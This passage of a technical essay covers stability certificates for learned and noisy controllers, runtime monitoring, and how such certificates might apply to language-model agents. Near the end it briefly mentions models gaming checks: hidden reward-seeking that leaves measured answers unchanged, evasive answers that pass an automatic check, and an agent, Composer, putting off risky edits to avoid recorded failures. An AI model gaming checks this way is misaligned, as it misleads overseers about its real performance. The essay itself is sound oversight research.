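They also compared how many dimensions each method could handle in ten minutes. Pipelines with SMT solvers handled between 2 and 10, and the exact polynomial method handled 20. The statistical method accepted a 500-dimensional system at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. But that system was linear, and engineers can find an exact Lyapunov function for a linear system by solving linear equations. The test shows that the procedure runs at this size, but not yet that it can certify large nonlinear systems that other methods can't.

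The 99.99% also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. The searches must have explored the region thoroughly, and the worst case must be an isolated peak, not a plateau. If no search enters a small area where V rises, the fitted distribution does not account for it. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a conditional certificate.

High dimensions also make the estimated end point very sensitive to errors in the fitted shape. The end point of the fitted distribution is μ − σ/ξ, where μ is its location, σ its scale and ξ its shape. For an ordinary smooth peak in N dimensions, their theorem gives ξ = −2/N, so in two dimensions the end point is one σ above μ. In 500 dimensions, ξ is −0.004 and the end point is 250σ above μ. If the fit gave −0.008 instead, the estimated end point would be only 125σ above μ, so an error of 0.004 in ξ could cause an unsafe region to be accepted.

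### When the model is wrong

A proof about the equations applies to the machine only if the equations do. In the cubic example, let the coefficient of x be a instead of 0.5:

x(t+1) = ax(t) + 0.5x(t)³

Consider the closed-loop system xₜ₊₁ = axₜ + 0.5xₜ³, with a between 0 and 1. The Lyapunov function V = x² decreases when a + 0.5x² < 1, so the region of attraction is |x| < √(2(1 − a)). If a rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the region shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.894. A trajectory that starts at 0.95, inside the region certified for a = 0.5, reaches 0.32 after five steps with a = 0.5, but with a = 0.6 it reaches 4.8 and keeps growing.

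Ordinary operation might not reveal the change. Near zero the system still returns quickly. If small random shocks disturb it, the scatter in its state rises by only about 8%, less than the typical 13% error of an estimate from 30 readings. The metric could therefore stay level while the system lost part of its region of attraction, and the loss would show only after a disturbance large enough to push the state into the lost part.

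A robust certificate allows for such errors. If the engineer knows only that a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, V = x² still falls for every possible a when |x| < 0.894. Tedrake calls such a V a common Lyapunov function. The guarantee holds even if a varies within that range from one step to the next. However, the certificate excludes starting points with |x| between 0.894 and 1, which would be safe if a were 0.5.

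Some errors move the equilibrium. If the rule 0.5x + 0.5x³ has an unknown constant offset of up to 0.1, the equilibrium may lie as far as 0.21 from zero, so no certificate can guarantee convergence to zero. V = x² can still show that every trajectory that starts within 0.87 of zero stays within that distance and ends up within about 0.21 of zero.

Hu and colleagues derive their range of possible models from the data. For the pendulum, they assumed that each measured rate of change could be wrong by up to 0.01, and required V to fall for every set of coefficients consistent with the measurements. More data made this requirement harder to meet, because their limit on the combined error allows for errors that all point in the worst direction. That limit grows with the square root of the number of samples, from 0.1 for 50 samples to 0.45 for 1,000. They could still certify the controller with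 1,000 samples. But the guarantee covers only errors in the coefficients, so it does not apply if the real pendulum has a kind of friction that is not on the list of terms.

Time steps introduce another approximation. Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified equations that update the pendulum every 0.05 seconds and treat its speed as constant in between. On average, the area they checked extended to speeds of about 28 radians a second, at which the pendulum turns 80° in one step. The largest certified regions therefore include states where the equations are probably least accurate.

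A certificate applies only to one set of weights, so any retraining of the controller requires a new verification. Verification takes seconds in two dimensions but 21 hours for the four-dimensional cart. If a team retrained the cart's controller every five hours, as often as Cursor retrains Composer, it would release four newer versions before the proof for the first one was finished.

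## Certificates under noise, at run time and for language models

The certificates for learned controllers require V to fall at every step, which random shocks make impossible. A system sitting exactly on its equilibrium has V = 0, so the next shock can only raise it. For noisy systems, engineers use the weaker Foster-Lyapunov condition, named partly after Gordon Foster, who published a version for queues in 1953. V has to fall only on average, and only outside some bounded set S:

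average V(next) ≤ V(now) − ε for every state outside S

Here ε is a fixed positive amount, and V may rise by a limited amount inside S. *Control Techniques for Complex Networks* (2007) treats systems with countably many states, all of which can reach some common state. Such a system has a settled long-run distribution exactly when some V meets the condition.

### Falling on average

Take the series with a pull, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + w(t), with shocks of size 1 and V = x². Then

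average V(next) = 0.81x² + 1

so the average change in V is 1 − 0.19x². It is negative only when |x| exceeds 1/√0.19 = 2.29, or 2.29 times the size of the shocks. For the random walk, the average V(next) is x² + 1, so V rises by 1 on average from every state:

| Present x | Average change in V, with pull | Chance that V falls, with pull | Average change in V, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0% | +1 |
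| 1 | +0.81 | 51% | +1 |
| 2.29 | 0 | 59% | +1 |
| 5 | −3.75 | 69% | +1 |
| 10 | −18 | 84% | +1 |

The boundary at 2.29 is also the typical distance of the series from zero. Once the variance settles, the average of x² is constant, so the rises inside the band cancel the falls outside it.

V does not fall on average inside the band, so a run of readings that stays there can't show it falling, however long the run is. An analyst could estimate the pull from those readings and extrapolate, but only by assuming that it is just as strong further out. That assumption fails in the earlier cubic example, where the pull weakens with distance from zero and reverses at |x| = 1. Direct evidence has to come from states well outside the band, which the series rarely reaches. It is beyond 5 about 3% of the time and beyond 10 about once in 75,000 steps.

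Proving that a function V of the system's state falls on average does not establish where the system settles. Suppose a system's state x has resting points at 10 and −10, and its noise is too weak to move it from one to the other. V = x² still falls on average when |x| is large, so the system meets the condition, but it may stay near −10 forever even though its makers wanted it to settle at 10.

*Yet another look at Harris' ergodic theorem for Markov chains* (Hairer and Mattingly, 2008) gives a second condition that excludes this. From every state with V below some level, the next state must have at least a fixed chance α of coming from one common distribution, so the starting state gradually stops mattering. Together with a slightly stronger fall in V, this guarantees a single long-run distribution and geometric convergence to it. The guaranteed speed can be very conservative. For the series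 with a pull, α is at most 0.35%, so the proof guarantees convergence of less than 0.35% a step, while the average position shrinks by 10% a step.

### Supermartingale certificates

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose average next value, given everything so far, is never above its present value. The gambler's stake in an e-process is a supermartingale when the tested claim is true, and V is one until the state enters S, so the same reasoning applies to both. If V starts at V(0) and cannot be negative, the probability that it reaches a level c before the state enters S is at most V(0)/c.

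Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, trained neural networks as V for noisy systems. They require V to fall by at least ε on average at each step outside a target region. Because ε is fixed, the average decrease can't keep shrinking toward zero like the terms of the harmonic series, so the system reaches the region with probability 1, after at most V(0)/ε steps on average. For example, if V(0) is 5 and ε is 0.05, the average is at most 100 steps, and the chance of needing 1,000 or more is at most 10%.

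To verify V, Lechner and colleagues' software checks a grid of states and requires an extra margin at each point, large enough to cover the states in between. It bounds the average of V(next) by dividing the possible shocks into cells and adding up the worst case in each, because sampling would give only a statistical bound. They verified two systems with two-dimensional states, one of them a pendulum. The finer grid needs roughly 100,000 points and, as with other grid methods, that number grows exponentially with the state's dimension.

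Their proof assumes that the system cannot leave the target region once it has entered. Noise often breaks this assumption, and Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) try to avoid it in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*. Their V must fall by ε on average wherever V is at least some level M. Outside the target region, V must exceed M by the most that a single step can add to V, plus a margin δ. They argue that a system that has reached V ≤ M will leave the region with probability at most some p below 1. The chance of leaving N times would then be at most pᴺ, so the system would eventually stay inside for good.

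That conclusion does not follow from their conditions. The bound p covers a single excursion above M, and a system that returns safely from one excursion will later start another. One counterexample is the series with a pull on the range from −10 to 10 and triangular noise between −1 and 1, with V = |x|, M = 2, δ = 1 and the target region |x| < 5. V falls by at least 0.2 on average whenever |x| ≥ 2, and no step is longer than 2, so all the conditions hold, with p = 0.8. But 18 shocks in a row above 0.9 would carry the state above 6 from any starting point, and every block of 18 steps has the same tiny chance of containing them. The system will therefore leave the region infinitely often, though very rarely. The conditions do guarantee that it always comes back, which is a weaker guarantee but may be enough for an engineer.

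Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025), in *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, certify a probability that depends on the starting point. If V falls on average at every state with V < c except the equilibrium, the system converges to the equilibrium with probability at least

1 − V(0)/c

In one example, they used the solver dReal to verify a quadratic V up to c = 2.3151 for an oscillator with a two-dimensional state. This formula gives a guaranteed probability of 96% from the point (0.2, 0), 76% from (0.5, 0) and only 3% from (1, 0). The true probabilities may be much higher. Su and colleagues used a neural network to certify a larger region.

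The method requires noise that vanishes at the equilibrium, such as shocks proportional to the state. The series with a pull receives shocks of the same size at every state, so it never converges to a point and has no certificate of this kind. A language model that samples its answers at random seems closer to the series with a pull.

### Checking a certificate while the system runs

An operator who has a certificate can compute V along the system's actual path and compare each change with the expected one. In the cubic example, V should fall by 61% in the next step from x = 0.5. If the coefficient of x has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, V falls by only 47%. An operator who checks only for rises in V would miss this, but comparing the two percentages shows after a single noise-free step that the model no longer fits.

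With noise, the operator has to average over many steps. Suppose the series with a pull has lost its pull and become a random walk. The average of V at each step is then 0.19x² above the certified value. This excess takes about 1,500 readings to reach three standard errors when x is around 1, but only about ten when x is around 10. Deliberately pushing x away from zero therefore makes monitoring far more informative, as in the tests that disturb a conversation and measure its return.

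Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) explain in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* why it helps to monitor the certificate as well as the system. No finite record can show that a system is unstable, because stability concerns the limit, and a system that has not converged after an hour might still converge later. A certificate's conditions must hold at every step, so a single step that violates them can refute it.

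Their main experiments concern safety. A barrier function B certifies that a system never enters an unsafe state. B starts at zero or above, is negative in every unsafe state, and may not fall so fast that it crosses zero. Yu and colleagues took a learned controller and barrier function for a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. They recorded states where the drone was unsafe or the barrier function broke one of its conditions, and retrained both networks on these states. For comparison, they also retrained the controller on unsafe states alone:

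| | Before | Retrained on unsafe states | Retrained on certificate violations too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in safe states | 93.99% | 96.61% | 99.13% |
| Time when B met its limit on falling | 45.38% | – | 90.66% |

At first, B broke its limit more than half the time, although the drone was unsafe only 6% of the time. A violation was therefore poor evidence of immediate danger, but good evidence that B did not prove the drone safe. After retraining, the drone was safer, but B still broke the limit 9% of the time, so the drone was still not certified. Yu and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee that repaired controllers are correct.

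Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, verify the certificate while the system runs, and only for states the system could reach soon. This can save a lot of computation. A grid with 100 points along each of six axes has a trillion points, whereas a single path needs about 100 at the same spacing.

The timing must allow for how long verification takes. Suppose the monitor observes a vehicle every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle needs two seconds to stop. Each check must cover the next 2.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. If a check fails, the vehicle still has time to stop before it reaches a state where the certificate might not hold.

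The monitor doesn't need access to the controller, so it would suit a system that developers retrain often. But it needs a reliable outer limit on where the system could go next, and that limit must allow for anything a new controller might do. The guarantee covers only the next few seconds, so the monitor can keep a vehicle safe without showing that the vehicle will ever converge.

### A language model above a certified loop

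For physical systems, engineers can keep the language model out of the part that needs the certificate. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, survey designs in which a fast, conventional controller keeps a machine stable while a language model occasionally changes its targets, limits or settings. They split the model's choice into the ideal one and an error:

θ = θ\* + δ

Du and Chan treat hallucinations, meaning plausible but wrong outputs, as an error δ in the controller's settings. If the controller's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in those settings, the error changes the output by at most L times |δ|. A controller with input-to-state stability then keeps the machine within some distance of its target state, and that distance grows with the error. Slow answers act as delays and failed calls as lost messages, both of which control engineers already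 know how to analyse.

For example, let a room's temperature x follow x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 0.1r, where r is the target that the model sets. If the right temperature is 20°C and the model's target is always within 2°C of it, the room ends up within 2°C of it too. If the model keeps setting the target to 40°C, a room that starts at 20°C reaches 38°C after 22 steps. The controller is stable throughout, and it tracks a wrong target as closely as a right one. A filter that accepts only targets between 16°C and 24°C would limit the lasting error to 4°C, whatever target the model set.

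Without such a filter, the bound on δ holds only with some probability. If each call independently has a 0.1% chance of a large error and the system calls the model once a minute, at least one large error will occur on 76% of days. A mistaken belief that stays in the model's context could also cause the same error on many consecutive calls.

Letting the model choose between certified controllers adds another risk. Suppose controller A turns the state (x1, x2) into (2x2, 0), while controller B turns it into (0, 2x1). Either one alone brings every state to zero within two steps. But if the model alternates between them, starting with A from (0, 1), the state becomes (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling in size at every step. Keeping each controller in place for at least two steps prevents this growth. A certificate therefore has to cover the switching as well as each controller.

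Du and Chan call their stability argument "a design template, not a theorem". Anyone applying it would have to establish a bound on the model's error for that application. The main theoretical gap they identify is the lack of Lyapunov proofs for such systems.

### Prediction errors that fall for the wrong reason

When the goal is to stabilise the agent's own behaviour, there is no conventional controller underneath. One possible substitute comes from the Kalman filter, which estimates a system's state by predicting each reading and using the prediction error to correct its estimate. In *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, Barak Or (2026) built a monitor for an agent that searches documents to answer questions. One list of numbers represents what the agent expects to find, and another represents the passage it retrieves. The prediction error is 1 minus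 the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The monitor raises an alarm when the average squared error over the last three steps is unusually high for a normal run.

In 120 episodes of 30 steps, the search tool began at step 5 to answer a different question from the one the agent had asked. The passages were genuine but irrelevant. On an alarm, a controller could switch to another tool, limit how much the agent adapted to new evidence, or restore an earlier state. Turning parts of it off gave these results:

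| Version | Episodes with an alarm | Detected cases that recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No controller | 7% | 0% |
| Full controller | 79% | 3% |
| Cannot restore an earlier state | 100% | 11% |
| Cannot limit adaptation | 100% | 19% |
| Cannot switch tools | 78% | 0% |

With the full controller, alarms came an average of 7.8 steps after the fault. About three episodes (3%) recovered, taking four steps on average.

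The alarm rates are hard to interpret because the controller in the published algorithm does nothing before its first alarm, so all five versions should raise a first alarm equally often. For the recovery rates, an episode counts as recovered when the prediction error returns to a low level. An agent can achieve this by adapting to the wrong evidence, so the 19% may include agents that settled on the wrong question.

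The prediction errors of the agent without a controller fell while its internal state moved far from the original question. If an agent moves its expectations 35% of the way towards the same wrong evidence at every step, only 1.3% of the prediction error remains after ten steps. Prediction error is therefore not a Lyapunov function for staying on the task, because it can reach zero when the agent is far from the task. The problem was visible in the agent's distance from its initial state, a measure Or used only for evaluation.

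### What a certificate for behaviour would need

A certificate for open-ended behaviour would first need an agreed description of the state. For a model with fixed weights and no tools, the state is the text so far, which anyone can read. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens, and nobody knows a small set of coordinates that summarises them well enough to predict what the model does next. Retraining, tools and stored memories add to the state.

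It would also need a target. A pendulum's target is a single state, such as hanging still or standing upright, but a useful conversation never returns to the same state, so its target would have to be a set of acceptable behaviours. The set would have to be defined precisely enough for software to decide whether a given state belongs to it. People disagree about which behaviours are acceptable, and the right answer to a request can change with the facts.

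Users are the main source of disturbances, and no reliable model of them exists. The supermartingale proofs assume that every disturbance is an independent draw from a known distribution. But users respond to what the language model has just written, learn from one another, and sometimes look for its weaknesses.

Finally, the certificate would need a bound on the model's error. If 3,000 randomly chosen requests produce no serious error, a developer can be 95% confident that the rate for such requests is below about 0.1%. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to about 1,000 serious errors, and the bound does not cover new kinds of request.

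Despite these gaps, one candidate for V is easy to compute. A developer can save an approved version of the model and measure the average KL divergence of the current version's answers from it on a fixed set of prompts. This is how the candidate compares with the requirements for a Lyapunov function:

| Requirement | Distance from the approved version |
|---|---|
| Zero at the target | Met, if the approved version is the target |
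| Positive everywhere else | Met only for changes that affect answers to the chosen prompts |
| States with low V form a bounded set | Unproved, because weights can change a lot without changing these answers |
| The target is an equilibrium | Unproved, and false if another round of training would change the approved version |
| V falls along every path, or on average outside a bounded set | Unproved |

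The second requirement allows for hidden changes, such as reward-seeking, that may not affect the answers. The fourth is basic because if training moves a model away from the approved version, the model cannot converge to that version and could at best stay near it.

Training can limit V without making it fall. Developers often subtract a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the reward. Suppose that the trained model's reward minus penalty is at least as high as the reference's reward, for which the penalty is zero. Then

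V ≤ (gain in average reward) / λ

With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.1, V is at most 10 on the training prompts. This bound is loose, since at V = 10 a typical answer is about 22,000 times as likely under the new model as under the reference. It also depends on the reference staying fixed, because a reference that moves with each round limits the total change no better than a sliding baseline does.

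A developer could test whether V falls by making versions that start at various distances from the approved one and checking whether a normal round of retraining brings the distant ones closer on average. The developer would need to measure each starting distance twice, independently, using one measurement to group the versions and the other to calculate the change. This would avoid the error that undermined the regressions on conversation drift. The result would be evidence about the tested versions, but it would not prove that V falls for all other versions.

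### Certifying what surrounds the model

Developers may do better to certify the conventional parts of a system first. Suppose a service receives 0.85 requests a second, makes up to four attempts at each, and can process one attempt a second. Let V be the average number of attempts that the waiting requests still need. If a share f of attempts fail independently, V changes while the server is busy by

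0.85(1 + f + f² + f³) − 1 per second

At a failure rate of 10%, V falls by 0.056 a second, so a backlog of 100 attempts clears in about half an hour on average. At 20%, the backlog grows by about 220 attempts an hour. The Foster-Lyapunov condition holds as long as the failure rate f stays below about 15%.

This certificate is useful even though it treats the language model as a source of random failures. It replaces a vague worry about overload with one number to monitor, f, and a team can use an e-process to test whether f has passed 15%. Spending caps and restricted permissions can give firmer guarantees. If software outside the model's control enforces a limit of $500 a day, the model can spend at most $182,500 a year, however its behaviour drifts.

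People may wrongly treat a certificate for the queue as a certificate for the model. If the model learned to give short, evasive answers that always passed the automatic check, f would fall and the queue would become more stable while the service became useless. Composer similarly avoided recorded failures by habitually putting off risky edits.

Researchers can also overstate what a certificate proves. Early in their survey, Du and Chan write that their framework "guarantees system stability", although they later present the argument as a template. Ansaripour and colleagues say that a system will eventually stay in its target region, but their conditions do not ensure this. An operator who relied on either statement might remove a safeguard, such as a backup controller, that the system still needed.

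Partial certificates seem worth having where a failure would be serious and the surrounding software is simple enough to analyse. The team should publish each certificate with the quantity it covers and the assumptions it depends on, and show those assumptions on the dashboard. For the queue, the dashboard would show the failure rate of individual attempts next to the 15% limit, along with a separate measure of answer quality.
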